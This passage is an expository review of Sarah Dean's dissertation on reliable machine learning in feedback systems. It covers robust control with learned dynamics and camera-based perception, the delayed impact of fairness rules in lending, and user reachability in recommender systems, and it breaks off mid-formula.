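# Sarah Dean's dissertation "Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems"

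## The problem the thesis sets and how its two parts fit together

*Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems* is Sarah Dean's doctoral thesis in electrical engineering and computer sciences, submitted at the University of California, Berkeley, in the summer of 2021. Dean studies machine learning models whose predictions lead to action. A car uses such a model to steer, a bank to make loans, and a video site to choose what to show next. Each action changes the world that the model has to predict, and Dean asks how to tell, before deployment, what the combined system will do.

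Benjamin Recht, Dean's adviser, chaired her committee. Going by her acknowledgments, the other two members match the two halves of the thesis. Francesco Borrelli pressed her to explain her goals in terms of traditional control engineering, and Moritz Hardt introduced her to research on fairness in machine learning. Most of the technical material first appeared in papers she wrote with others. Her coauthors were Horia Mania, Nikolai Matni, Stephen Tu, Vickie Ye and Recht on control; Lydia T. Liu, Esther Rolf, Max Simchowitz, Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Hardt on lending; and Mihaela Curmei, Sarah Rich and Recht on recommender systems. The attempt to treat these topics as one problem comes mostly in Dean's introduction.

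### From a fixed dataset to a feedback loop

Engineers usually build predictive models with supervised learning. They fit a model to examples with known answers, then measure how often it errs on new examples from the same source. One of Dean's cases is a lane detector, software that finds the lane in a camera image. Suppose an engineer trains one on pictures taken while a careful human drives, and it finds the lane correctly in 99 of 100 new pictures from the same driver. As long as the software only labels pictures, that accuracy is most of what anyone needs to know.

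Now let it steer. Its output turns the wheel, the wheel moves the car, and the car's new position determines the next picture. This cycle is a feedback loop. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with such loops, has a standard notation for them. The state xₜ collects the variables that describe the system at time t, such as the car's position and speed. The dynamics f are the rule that produces the next state:

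xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ)

Here uₜ is the action (the steering) and wₜ is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The state xₜ may not be directly observable. The observation is yₜ = g(xₜ, vₜ), in this case a picture, where vₜ is measurement noise. A policy, or controller, is the rule that turns the observations so far into the next action.

The 99 percent figure applies only to the human driver's pictures. One misread image can turn the car slightly toward the kerb, where the camera records views that a careful driver almost never produced. Statisticians call this distribution shift, meaning that the inputs no longer come from the same source as the training data. The detector does worse on the new views, and its mistakes push the car further off course, so the errors accumulate. Another problem is that a single picture shows where the car is but not how fast it is sliding sideways, so two identical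 pictures can require different steering. This is called partial observability.

Dean points out that if an engineer collects data while one controller is in use, then uses the data to design a better one, the new controller will produce different observations. Any statistical guarantee has to allow for that change.

She also constructs a small example to show that a low average sensing error does not guarantee stability. The state is a single number, say a car's distance from the middle of the lane, and without correction it multiplies by some factor a, greater than 1, at every step. A learned sensor reports the distance perfectly everywhere between −Γ and Γ except at one point, where it reports zero. From Γ outward it always reports zero. The average error inside the interval is zero because a single point has no width. Two well-chosen pushes can still destabilize the system. The first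 puts the car on the bad point. If the controller uses only the latest reading, it makes no correction, and the second push moves the car out to Γ. The sensor reports zero from then on, so the controller never corrects the car's position and the distance keeps growing.

For example, with a = 1.1, Γ = 1 and the bad point at 0.9, one uncorrected step takes the car to 0.99, and a push of 0.01 moves it to 1. Fifty steps later, the distance is about 117.

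The example depends on Dean's assumption of a worst-case disturbance, since a random gust would hit one exact point with probability zero. But real detectors fail over small regions, and a car that drives for long enough may well enter one. In Dean's driving simulations, a car lost stability without an adversarial disturbance. Its route lay inside the area covered by its training images, but the images showed too few headings at each location. The position estimates failed, and the car left the route and then the covered area before losing stability.

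Better perception would not prevent every failure, because an accurate prediction can still lead to a bad action. A lender that uses applicants' zip codes may predict repayment better but end up redlining, or refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods. A video site may raise engagement with material that harms its viewers' mental health. These harms can occur even when the model works as designed, because its designers chose the wrong objective.

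### Optimal control, kept and then dropped

Part I of the thesis starts from the optimal control problem, which is to choose the policy that minimizes a cost c over the whole run of states and actions, given the dynamics f and the observations g. Classical control theory has tractable solutions in restricted settings where both f and g are known. Dean studies what happens when one of the two has to be learned from data. Her chapter on the linear quadratic regulator, the problem of steering a system with linear dynamics at the lowest average quadratic cost, assumes that the dynamics are unknown and the state is observed directly. In the chapter on cameras, the dynamics are known but the sensor model is not. The theorems give an amount of data that is enough to keep the system within bounds and close to the best possible cost.

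Both chapters simplify the problem by assuming linear dynamics, which a real car has only approximately. Dean presents them as a foundation, which she says is needed because malfunctions in automated vehicle control had already killed drivers and pedestrians.

Dean does not formulate Part II as a control problem, although she could have. A bank's customers, for example, have a state made up of their debts, incomes and credit scores. Loans change that state, so each round of applicants is partly a product of the last round's decisions. Her reasons are that the relevant quantities are difficult to measure, people are predictable only to a limited degree, and there is no single determinate way to translate human values into a mathematical objective.

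Those reasons apply to almost every part of the formula. Difficult measurement undermines g, limited predictability undermines f, and the trouble with values undermines c. An engineer who used the formula anyway would be optimizing, in Dean's words, "a questionable objective subject to incorrect dynamical models".

She uses a one-step feedback model instead. She takes a simple decision rule, applies it once, and works out the immediate effect on the people concerned. For lending, she asks how a group's average credit score changes after one round of loans. For recommender systems, she asks what a user could get the system to suggest next by acting differently, for example by changing some ratings.

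The lending model includes feedback only in a limited sense, because it stops before the changes that loans cause can affect the next round of decisions. Dean argues that the designer of a system usually knows how long it will run before someone evaluates and perhaps redesigns it, and that over longer periods changes in the wider economy may outweigh the effect of the loans. She adds that nothing formal prevents applying the model repeatedly. This defence works for a lender that reviews its rules every year. It works less well for the concern that opens her discussion of these systems, which is that they reshape a population over time, because a model of one round cannot show that happening.

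She also does not apply the third reason everywhere. Later in the lending chapter, she writes down an objective, a weighted sum of profit and welfare, and derives the rule that maximizes it. This still leaves out the dynamics, but it expresses values as numbers, and she acknowledges that the result depends heavily on the model that supplies them.

### What counts as reliable

Dean does not formally define "reliable", the first word of her title, in the introduction or in the chapters on control and lending, and its meaning varies. In the introduction it names a general aim. In the chapter on the linear quadratic regulator, she distinguishes it from safety. Limits on the state make a system safe by keeping it out of dangerous regions, while limits on the control input make it reliable by preventing the controller from saturating (asking for more than the motor or the brakes can deliver). At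 the end of the camera chapter, she follows the engineering convention of measuring reliability by the number of nines, remarking that certain measures of rare, large losses need billions of samples to guarantee "five 9s", or 99.999 percent.

Safety is better defined, at least in Part I. The controller has to stabilize the system, meaning that the state must not grow without limit. Where the designer sets limits on the state and the input, the controller has to respect those too. They take the form of linear inequalities:

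F xₜ ≤ b and G uₜ ≤ d, at every time t and for every disturbance within an assumed bound

For the car, one row of F and b might encode "no more than one metre left of centre". The inequalities have to hold in the worst case, whereas the cost only has to be low on average, so the car may waste a little fuel on a windy day but must never end up in a ditch. The guarantee covers only what the inequalities specify, so it doesn't cover avoiding a pedestrian unless someone included that in the limits. Because the controller relies on a model estimated from data, the guarantee also holds only with some probability. It can fail if the data are so misleading that the true system lies outside the estimated margin of error.

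Dean adds equity, agency and wellbeing to safety, and she sees a further difficulty in guaranteeing them, because they must first be translated into technical specifications. Much of Part II is spent defining them. Dean defines wellbeing as the average change in a group's score, and agency as the best chance a user can obtain, by any permitted action, of having a given item recommended. Other researchers had already proposed formulas for equity, such as the requirement to lend to two groups at equal rates, and Dean asks whether these formulas help the groups they are meant to protect.

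Reliability seems to be a general term for whatever properties matter in a given system, once someone has managed to specify them. That fits the end of the introduction, where Dean writes that reliable machine learning needs progress both in guaranteeing such properties and in defining them. But such a general term gives us no way to rank two systems when the properties conflict. In some of her lending cases, for example, equal lending rates lower the disadvantaged group's average score, and it is unclear whether the lender that satisfies the equity formula is the more reliable one.

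### Safety and discovery in the 2021 talks

A few months before she submitted the thesis, Dean gave a simpler account of how its two parts fit together, based on reachability, or which states a system can get to. She presented it in her talk *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems* (2021), for the University of Chicago on 8 February and for the University of Pennsylvania and New York University in March. The talk's abstract relates safety to the parts of the state space that the system avoids, and discovery to the parts it can be driven to. Reachability has roots in the analysis of dynamical systems and in formal verification, where engineers prove, for example, that a circuit can never enter a forbidden configuration.

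Safety and discovery are logically related. A safety claim is a "for all" statement that every disturbance within the assumed bound leaves the car out of the ditch. A discovery claim is a "there exists" statement that some set of ratings would bring a certain video to the top of a user's list. The two also differ in what acts on the system. Wind and sensor errors disturb the car, and the designer wants to keep it safe despite them. On the video site, users change their recommendations through their ratings, and Dean wants them to be able to reach the video.

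Neither claim depends on a correct forecast. A robust controller has to work for every system within the margin of error around the estimated model, so there is no need to know which one is the true system. Dean's measure for recommender systems takes the best case over every action available to the user, so she doesn't need to model what users will actually do. She considers this a main advantage of the measure because it separates the limits the system imposes from those that come from people's habits.

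The recommender chapter fits the scheme, because Dean defines and uses reachability there, but Part I fits only in places. Proving that the state stays within fixed limits means proving that it cannot reach anything outside them, and in the camera chapter she proves that under certain conditions the system stays in a region around its training data. A common way to prove such claims over unlimited time is to compute an invariant set, a region that the system cannot leave once it is inside, but in the chapter on the linear quadratic regulator Dean notes that her method does not need one. She instead uses robust control to trace how an error in the model alters the whole path of the system. Much of what she proves in Part I also concerns how far a learned controller falls short of the best one in cost, which is a separate question from reachability because two controllers can avoid the same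 states and still differ widely in cost.

Lending fits worst, and Dean does not mention it in the abstract of the talk, where she names robotics and recommendation systems as her settings. The lending chapter centers on the outcome curve, which plots the average change in a group's score against the share of the group that the lender selects. The stretch where the average score falls, which Dean labels active harm, can loosely be read as an "avoid" region. But an average can rise while many individual scores drop, and the curve does not show which states any particular borrower can reach or is safe from. In the introduction to the written thesis, Dean brings in reachability only for recommender systems, and she connects the thesis's two parts through the feedback loop itself.

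## Controlling a physical system with a learned model

Part I of the thesis builds on the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a textbook problem in optimal control. The system has linear dynamics:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ

The matrix A describes how the state changes without intervention, B describes the effect of the control input, and wₜ is random noise. The goal is to minimize the long-run average of xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ, where Q sets the penalty for straying from the target and R sets the penalty for control effort. An engineer who knows A and B can find the exact solution with a matrix equation called the Riccati equation. The best controller is u = K*x, which multiplies the current state by a fixed matrix K*.

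If A and B are unknown, the obvious approach is to estimate them and compute the controller as if the estimates were exact, which is called certainty equivalence. This often works, but a controller that suits the estimated system can destabilize the real one. In *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017) proposed a more careful procedure called Coarse-ID control. "ID" stands for system identification, the engineering term for fitting a model to a system. They estimate A and B, bound the error in the estimates, and design a controller that stabilizes every system within that bound.

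### Estimating the dynamics

The data come from repeated experiments. Each one starts the system at zero, feeds it random inputs for a few steps and records the states. Least squares then picks the A and B that best predict each next state, by minimizing the sum of ‖Axₜ + Buₜ − xₜ₊₁‖². Write ε_A and ε_B for the errors in the two estimates, where the size of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector. With n states, p inputs and N experiments, the bound on B is

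ε_B ≤ 16 (σ_w/σ_u) √((n + 2p) log(36/δ) / N)

where σ_w and σ_u are the standard deviations of the noise and of the random inputs, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Halving the error takes four times as many experiments. The bound on A has the same form, except that it improves when inputs and noise move the state strongly in every direction. Dean and colleagues point out the odd consequence that heavily damped systems are easy to control but hard to estimate, while unstable ones are the reverse.

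The constants are very loose. For a three-state system that Dean simulates in the thesis, with δ at 5 percent, the bound on the error in B is still about 11 after 120 experiments, although B has size 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 1.5 million experiments. Dean and colleagues suggest the bootstrap for practical use. The engineer simulates new data from the fitted model, refits, and measures how far the new estimates are from the old ones. After many repetitions, the engineer uses a high percentile of those distances as the error bound.

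### Describing a controller by its response to noise

The remaining step is to find the controller, but searching over K directly is awkward. A disturbance w becomes (A + BK)ᵏw after k steps, so K gets multiplied by itself repeatedly, which makes the optimization problem nonconvex. In a convex problem, the function being minimized is shaped like a bowl, so a search that keeps going downhill ends at the best solution, but without that shape the search can get stuck at a worse one.

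System Level Synthesis, a framework that Wang and colleagues had recently developed, avoids this by changing what the designer searches over. Take the simplest possible system, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ, with K = −0.5. A single push of size 1 produces the states 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, along with the inputs −0.5, −0.25, −0.125 and so on. Those two lists determine what the system will do under any sequence of pushes, because in a linear system the effects of separate pushes add up. Call the lists Φₓ and Φᵤ. They have to satisfy

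Φₓ(1) = I and Φₓ(k+1) = AΦₓ(k) + BΦᵤ(k)

where I is the identity matrix. This is just the system's dynamics applied to a single push. The equations are linear, so the average of two valid pairs of lists is also valid, and the LQR cost is convex in the lists. Every stable pair that satisfies the equations corresponds to a stabilizing controller, which the designer can recover from the lists. The designer can therefore choose the response first and work back to the controller. The lists are infinitely long, but Dean proves that the loss from cutting them off shrinks exponentially with the length kept, and in her simulations 32 steps were enough.

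The lists also show what happens when the model is wrong. Suppose the designer uses the estimates and then runs the controller on the true system. The modelling errors act like an extra disturbance that feeds back into the system, with relative size

Δ = (error in A)·Φₓ + (error in B)·Φᵤ

If the norm of Δ is below 1, each round of feedback is weaker than the last and the true system is stable. The controller's cost on the true system is then at most 1/(1 − ‖Δ‖) times its cost on the estimated system. The designer knows only the error bounds ε_A and ε_B, so the design keeps ‖Δ‖ at or below some number γ < 1 for all errors within those bounds. For each γ the problem is convex, and a one-dimensional search finds the best γ.

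### The guarantee, and a system where certainty equivalence fails

Let J be the cost of this robust controller on the true system and J* the cost of the best controller. Dean and colleagues prove that

(J − J*)/J* ≤ 5(ε_A + ε_B‖K*‖)‖ℜ‖

as long as (ε_A + ε_B‖K*‖)‖ℜ‖ is at most 1/5. Here ‖ℜ‖ is the most that the system can amplify a disturbance signal under its best controller. A system that needs strong corrections, or that amplifies noise even when well controlled, requires a better model.

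In the one-dimensional system above, let the state cost be q = 1 and the effort cost r = 2. The Riccati equation gives K* = −0.5, and ‖ℜ‖ is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If both estimates are off by at most 0.02, the product is (0.02 + 0.01) × 2 = 0.06, so the excess cost is at most 30 percent. If they may be off by 0.1, the product is 0.3, which is over the limit. The theorem gives no guarantee once the error bound reaches about 0.067. J is the square root of the average quadratic cost, so a 30 percent excess in J allows an excess of up to 69 percent in that average, which LQR minimizes.

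Control can still work well without the guarantee. In this example, we can calculate directly that with errors of 0.1, certainty equivalence has an excess quadratic cost of about 3 percent in the worst case.

The three-state system in the thesis tolerates much less estimation error. Each state grows by 1 percent per step and leaks slightly into its neighbours, and the objective penalizes control effort a thousand times as heavily as deviation, so the best controller corrects very gently. If we ignore the leakage and the engineer estimates one state's growth factor as 0.95 instead of 1.01, the model predicts that the state will shrink without control, and the certainty-equivalent controller does too little to stop it growing.

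Dean repeated the estimation 100 times. With 60 experiments per estimate, the certainty-equivalent controller stabilized the true system in only about 80 of the 100 cases, and a designer could not have detected the failures from the design procedure. With the robust procedure, a designer can tell when the uncertainty is too large because the optimization has no solution. But when the certainty-equivalent controller did stabilize the system, it often performed better than the robust one.

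### Is robust control too cautious?

Mania, Tu and Recht showed in 2019 that once the errors are small enough, the excess cost of certainty equivalence is of order ε², while the guarantee for the robust method is of order ε. In the one-dimensional example, reducing the errors from 0.1 to 0.02 cuts the worst excess cost of certainty equivalence from about 3 percent to about 0.1 percent.

This matters most for a controller that keeps learning while it runs. Its regret is its total extra cost over T steps compared with the best controller. Suppose it adds random inputs of variance v to learn. These inputs add about vT to the cost and reduce the model error ε to about 1/√(vT). Under certainty equivalence, the model error adds about ε²T, or 1/v, and choosing v to balance the two costs gives regret of order √T. Under the robust method, the model error adds about εT, and the best choice of v gives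 regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the regret is 1,000 under certainty equivalence and 10,000 under the robust method.

Dean accepts the point and recommends robust control when data are scarce. Her choice of objective also accounts for part of the caution. Fixing γ at 0.999 keeps the stability requirement but stops minimizing the upper bound on the cost. Controllers designed this way did nearly ten times better, but she had no performance guarantee for them.

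For plain LQR with plenty of data, the robust method does seem too conservative. An engineer can still use the robust theory as a check, because the test ‖Δ‖ < 1 applies to any linear controller, including a certainty-equivalent one. A controller that passes is guaranteed to stabilize every system within the error bound.

### Exploring without breaking the limits

The case for robustness is stronger when the state and the input have hard limits. The response lists make worst cases easy to compute. If the noise never exceeds 0.1, the one-dimensional system with K = −0.5, started at zero, stays within 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.2 of its target. Limits on the state become convex conditions on the lists, with an extra margin for model error.

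Learning the model requires disturbing the system. Dean designs a controller from a rough initial model, adds random excitation to its control inputs, and counts that excitation as extra noise when checking the limits. Doubling the excitation cuts the data needed for a given accuracy to roughly a quarter, but it also pushes the system closer to its limits, so tight limits slow learning. As the model improves, the required safety margin shrinks, and the controller can tolerate more excitation or meet tighter limits.

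Dean tested this on a double integrator, a system with a position and a velocity in which the input changes the velocity. Both states had to stay between −8 and 8 and the input between −4 and 4. With initial model errors of 0.1, she could design controllers that explored safely from some starting points. The guarantee on cost needed a more accurate model because it relies on a controller that satisfies the limits with a double margin, and no such controller existed for errors of 0.05 or more. At 0.03 or less, the double margin added almost nothing to the cost. Cost is measured relative to the best linear controller, but a nonlinear one may do better when there are hard limits.

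The thesis leaves open whether a learning controller can achieve √T regret while respecting such limits. Dean doubted that certainty equivalence would be valid in that setting. In *Stronger Regret Bounds for Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024), Benjamin Schiffer and Lucas Janson showed that √T regret is achievable for systems with one state and one input. They found that enforcing the limit itself provides some exploration, which offsets the performance lost by being careful. Their theorem doesn't cover systems with several states, such as the double integrator.

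Another limitation is that Dean's method for learning from a single continuous run needs a controller that already stabilizes the system, as does much of the work she surveys. She cites a method by Treven and colleagues that constructs such a controller from data, given a prior distribution over possible systems. Xinyi Chen and Elad Hazan's *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2021) presents an algorithm that needs no initial controller. It has √T regret on LQR, plus a start-up term that grows exponentially with the complexity of the system. Chen and Hazan proved that no method can avoid such a term in general, so knowing a stabilizing controller in advance still helps a great deal with large unstable systems.

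### Steering by camera

In the camera chapter, the engineer knows the dynamics matrices A and B. A perception map, trained on images with known positions, estimates part of the state from each new image, and the controller treats that estimate as a noisy sensor reading. As with the lane detector, errors in the estimate can make the system drift, which can in turn make the errors larger.

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, deal with this using two inequalities. They assume that near the training data, the error grows by at most S for each unit of distance from the nearest training state. If R₀ is the largest error on the training data, then

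error ≤ R₀ + S × (distance from the training data)

The controller, in turn, limits how far errors can push the car:

distance from the training data ≤ D + ‖Φₓₑ‖ × error

Here D is how far the planned route itself strays from the training data, and ‖Φₓₑ‖ is the controller's sensitivity to sensor errors, which the designer can reduce up to a point. Substituting one inequality into the other gives

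error ≤ (R₀ + S·D) / (1 − S‖Φₓₑ‖)

This holds if S‖Φₓₑ‖ is below 1 and the car stays within the radius where the assumption about S applies. (The paper and the thesis print the numerator as R₀ + D, but their proof gives the version here.) For example, with R₀ = 0.1, S = 0.5, D = 0.2 and a sensitivity of 1, the error never exceeds 0.4 and the car stays within 0.6 of its training data. At a sensitivity of 1.8 the bound on the error rises to 2, and at 2 there is no bound. But a less sensitive controller follows its route less closely, so an ambitious route requires a better perception map or wider training data.

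For a certain class of systems, this condition is necessary to guarantee stability. Dean and colleagues construct an error pattern with slope S that destabilizes any design that violates it. A real camera may have a less harmful error pattern.

They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator with detailed graphics, but the vehicle followed a simple double-integrator model rather than realistic car physics. One perception map was a neural network trained on about 30,000 images. Another was visual odometry, which matches each new image to a database of about 200 images with known positions. Across 200 runs with each map, the robust controllers kept the vehicle near the training data. Standard controllers that treated the estimates as ordinary sensor readings drove it away from the data until perception failed.

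### Replacing caution with dense data

In *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, Dean and Recht (2020) try the opposite approach of collecting so much data that the controller can safely ignore perception errors. Their perception map finds training images similar to the current one and averages the positions recorded with them. They gather the data by driving the system to random points across the whole region and labeling the images with readings from a simple, noisy position sensor.

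A low average error is not enough, as the earlier example of a single bad point showed, so the analysis bounds the error everywhere in the region at once. This requires a lot of data. With T samples and d dimensions that affect the image, the bound shrinks as T^(−1/(d+4)), up to logarithmic factors. For a drone whose camera view depends on two position coordinates, halving the bound takes about 2⁶ = 64 times as much data. If the image depended on all six coordinates of the camera's position and orientation, it would take about 1,024 times as much.

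Dean uses a simulated drone with a downward-facing camera to show what happens outside the sampled region. The training flights traced circles with radii of 35 to 45 metres. The drone then followed a slightly squashed circle that came within 38 metres of the centre. When she squashed the route further, to 32 metres, the drone flew into an area with few training images and its position errors grew. It left the sampled region and lost stability. Perception briefly came back, but the drone did not recover.

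Success also depends on the choice of perception map. The car that failed the driving test for lack of training images at different headings completed the same route when it used a mapping system that added new images to its database as it drove.

Later researchers have used parts of this work with less predictable sensors. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) uses a robust barrier function from Dean and her coauthors. This is a condition on the input that keeps the system in a safe region despite uncertainty about its state. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes Dean's guarantees as covering only "simple perception noises". That is a little harsh, since her error bound depends on where the car is, but her main analysis assumes that the same state always produces the same image. She expects many of her results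 to extend to noise that the perception map can tolerate, such as random pixel noise or small obstructions. The guarantee does not cover changes in the scene that mislead the map.

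## Measuring the effects of lending rules and recommender systems on people

Dean has no counterpart to the matrices A and B for people, so she uses the one-step feedback model. Most of the lending chapter, including its test of fairness rules, comes from *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), by Liu, Dean and colleagues. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) counts the 2018 paper among the earliest technical work on the effects of fairness rules over time.

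### One round of loans

A borrower repays with probability ρ, which depends on the credit score. In Dean's simulations, repaying adds 75 points to the score and defaulting removes 150. In one version, the bank gains 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. The averages are

borrower's change in score = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

bank's profit = ρ − 4(1 − ρ)

The borrower breaks even at a 67 percent chance of repaying and the bank at 80 percent. Someone with a 70 percent chance would gain 7.5 points on average, but the bank would lose half a unit, so it refuses the loan. Someone with a 60 percent chance would lose 15 points on average, so a fairness rule that gets this person a loan is likely to harm them.

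The outcome curve adds up these changes across a group. The bank lends to the highest scores first, so each further loan goes to a riskier borrower, and the curve rises and then falls. Take a made-up group A that divides into five equal parts:

| Share of group with loans | Repayment chance of the last fifth added | Their average change | Average change for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
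| 40% | 70% | +7.5 | +12 |
| 60% | 60% | −15 | +9 |
| 80% | 50% | −37.5 | +1.5 |
| 100% | 40% | −60 | −10.5 |

A bank that seeks only profit lends to the top fifth of the group, and the group's average score rises by 10.5 points. Lending rates between 20 and 50 percent raise the average more, which Liu and colleagues call relative improvement. Rates from 50 to about 82 percent still raise it, but by less than lending for profit alone does (relative harm). Rates above that lower the average score (active harm).

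In this model, profit-seeking can never cause active harm. This follows almost directly from the assumption that every loan the bank finds profitable also helps the borrower on average. Liu and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that a bank loses the whole loan in a default but earns only the interest when the borrower repays. The assumption won't suit every lender. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) cites research showing that profit-maximizing loans can hurt borrowers.

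### Two fairness rules, with good and bad results

Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to both groups at the same rate. Equal opportunity requires the bank to lend at the same rate to the people in each group who would repay. Under either rule, the bank picks the most profitable policy that complies.

Suppose that in group B, nine people in ten have a 95 percent chance of repaying and the rest have a 50 percent chance. Without a rule, the bank lends to 90 percent of B and 20 percent of A. If the groups are equally large, parity leads the bank to lend to 40 percent of each, which gives A its best possible outcome. But B's average gain drops from 57 points to about 26, and A's outcome curve does not show this loss.

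If A is only 12 percent of the population, the profit from B outweighs any losses on A, so the bank keeps lending to 90 percent of B and raises A's rate to match. A's average score then falls by 4.5 points. Equal opportunity has much the same effect, putting A's lending rate at 40 percent when the groups are the same size and at about 91 percent when A is small.

Equal opportunity, unlike parity, can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group, A. Suppose 30 percent of A have a 95 percent chance of repaying and the rest have a 5 percent chance. A profit-seeking bank lends only to the 30 percent, who make up 89 percent of A's expected repayers. In B, half the people have a 90 percent chance of repaying and half have a 70 percent chance. The bank lends only to the first half, who make up 56 percent of B's expected repayers. If A is small, the most profitable way to equalize these shares is to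 cut A's lending rate from 30 to 19 percent. Liu and colleagues trace this effect to high inequality within the disadvantaged group and conclude that neither rule is better in all settings.

Dean tested the rules on a sample of 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, with 12 percent of people Black and 88 percent White. She estimated repayment from records of who had gone at least 90 days without paying a debt. When a default cost the bank 4 times what a repaid loan earned, parity caused active harm by lowering the Black group's average score. Equal opportunity and profit-seeking did not, and their effects on that group were similar. When a default cost 10 times what a repaid loan earned, none of the policies caused active harm. At that ratio the bank needs a 91 percent chance of repayment to break even, so it also lends less to White applicants, which lowers the lending rate that both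 groups share under parity.

The scores and defaults are real, but the score changes of +75 for repayment and −150 for default are assumptions, and the conclusion about parity depends on them. In the made-up example with the small group A, if a default lowered a score by 75 points instead of 150, lending to 90 percent of A would raise its average score by 19.5 points, compared with 12 under profit-seeking. The model also assumes that a refusal doesn't affect the applicant's score, although Liu and colleagues show how to add such an effect.

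The case for fairness rules is stronger if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's chances of repaying. Suppose it wrongly gives A's best borrowers a 75 percent chance. Without a rule, it lends to nobody in A and the group gains nothing. Any lending rate up to about 82 percent would leave the group better off than that, compared with a limit of 50 percent when the scores are accurate. Underestimation also lowers the rate the bank chooses under parity, which makes overshooting less likely.

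A single round of lending doesn't show all the harm. Of 100 borrowers with a 70 percent chance of repaying, about 70 gain 75 points and 30 lose 150. The average goes up, but a bank with the same cutoff would probably refuse those 30 next time. Lending can also change who applies. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a model by Zhang and colleagues in which the number of customers in a group depends on how many stay and how many new ones arrive. The outcome curve leaves this out because it holds the group fixed. Dean notes that D'Amour and colleagues later studied the equilibrium of her model over repeated rounds.

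### Putting a price on welfare

A bank that wants to help group A could maximize A's average score subject to a cap on lost profit, as Liu and colleagues propose. In the five-part example, the bank would lend to 40 percent of A if the cap allowed, whatever the size of B. This approach requires a good forecast of how loans change scores. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) extends the idea to learning from data by searching for the most accurate classifier that satisfies constraints on its later effects on people.

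Rolf and colleagues, who include Dean, generalize this approach. Each person has a profit score p and a welfare score w, and the institution selects everyone for whom

(1 − α)p + αw ≥ 0

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on welfare. The borrower with a 70 percent chance of repaying has p = −0.5 and w = 7.5, and gets a loan once α reaches about 0.06. The borrower with a 60 percent chance has p = −1 and w = −15 and never gets one.

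A fairness constraint is a special case in which everyone in a group gets the same welfare score. Suppose parity makes the bank accept anyone in A who costs it no more than 2 units and reject anyone in B who would earn it less than 0.5. The bank would make the same decisions with α = 0.5 if it gave everyone in A a welfare score of +2 and everyone in B a score of −0.5. The weakness of parity is that it implies a score of +2 even for a borrower in A whom the loan would probably hurt.

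The direct approach also has a weakness, because it requires measuring welfare. Rolf and colleagues show that the loss from using estimated scores is at most the average error in each score, weighted by 1 − α for profit and α for welfare. When the estimates are very poor, trying to improve welfare can reduce it. In a test on choosing which abalone to harvest, where welfare meant sparing younger animals, 33 training examples were enough for a useful trade-off, but with 16, giving welfare any weight made it worse.

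They also applied the method to 39,817 YouTube videos, measuring profit by view counts and welfare by a quality score based on the estimated probability that a video promoted a debunked conspiracy theory. Compared with the policy that maximized engagement, a policy with 0.1 percent less engagement had 1.1 percent higher average quality. Further along the trade-off curve, raising quality by 0.3 percent lowered engagement by 5.2 percent. They checked the curve against 541 hand-labeled videos, but the quality score had been trained on those same videos, so the check was probably too favourable.

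### What a user can reach

Unlike the YouTube calculation, in which only the site makes choices, Dean's recommender chapter is about what viewers can do. *Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) calls an item reachable for a user if some allowed change to the user's ratings would make the system recommend it. A user's recourse is the share of unseen items that the user can reach. Availability is the share of all items that at least one user can reach.

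Dean studies matrix factorization, a common method that assigns a vector to each user and each item and predicts a user's rating of an item as the dot product of their vectors. When a user adds or edits ratings, the system recomputes that user's vector and keeps the item vectors fixed.

If four items are at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) and (0.2, 0.2), the last lies inside the triangle formed by the others, since it equals 0.4 times the first plus 0.4 times the second plus 0.2 times the third. Its predicted rating is always the same weighted average of the other three predicted ratings. An average cannot exceed the largest of the values averaged, so the fourth item can never be a user's single top recommendation, however they change their ratings. A user at (1, 1), for example, gets predictions of 1, 1, −2 and 0.4. If the fourth item moved to (0.6, 0.6), outside the triangle, its predicted rating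 for that user would be 1.2, the highest of the four.

In general, when a system recommends one item at a time, the available items are the corners of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing all the item vectors. Longer lists can make more items available. For example, the item at (0.2, 0.2) ranks second for a user at (1, 0), so it can appear in a list of two.

Adding dimensions to the vectors tends to put more items at corners, but users then need to control more ratings to steer their recommendations. If ratings can take any value, a user can reach every available item by controlling as many ratings as there are dimensions, provided the vectors of the rated items are linearly independent. A user who controls fewer ratings may be unable to move in some directions.

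Dean and her coauthors audited models trained on the MovieLens 10M dataset, which has about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films by 71,567 users. With 16 dimensions, about 60 percent of the films passed their availability test for users who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 dimensions, about 99 percent passed. The films that failed had fewer ratings and lower average ratings. Dean and her coauthors treat the 40 percent that failed with 16 dimensions as unavailable, but the test gives only a lower bound on availability. It checks whether a user whose vector equals the film's vector would see the film, and users with other vectors may see some of the films that failed.

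The dissertation estimates recourse for 100 users and the 1,000 most-rated films. Users with short histories had more recourse in small models, while users with long histories had more in large models. When users could react to only five new films, five random films gave them slightly more recourse than the five with the highest predicted ratings.

### The best chance of seeing an item

Many recommenders choose partly at random. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, therefore replace the yes-or-no question with the highest probability of a recommendation that a user can achieve. The system recommends item i with probability

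exp(βsᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βsⱼ)

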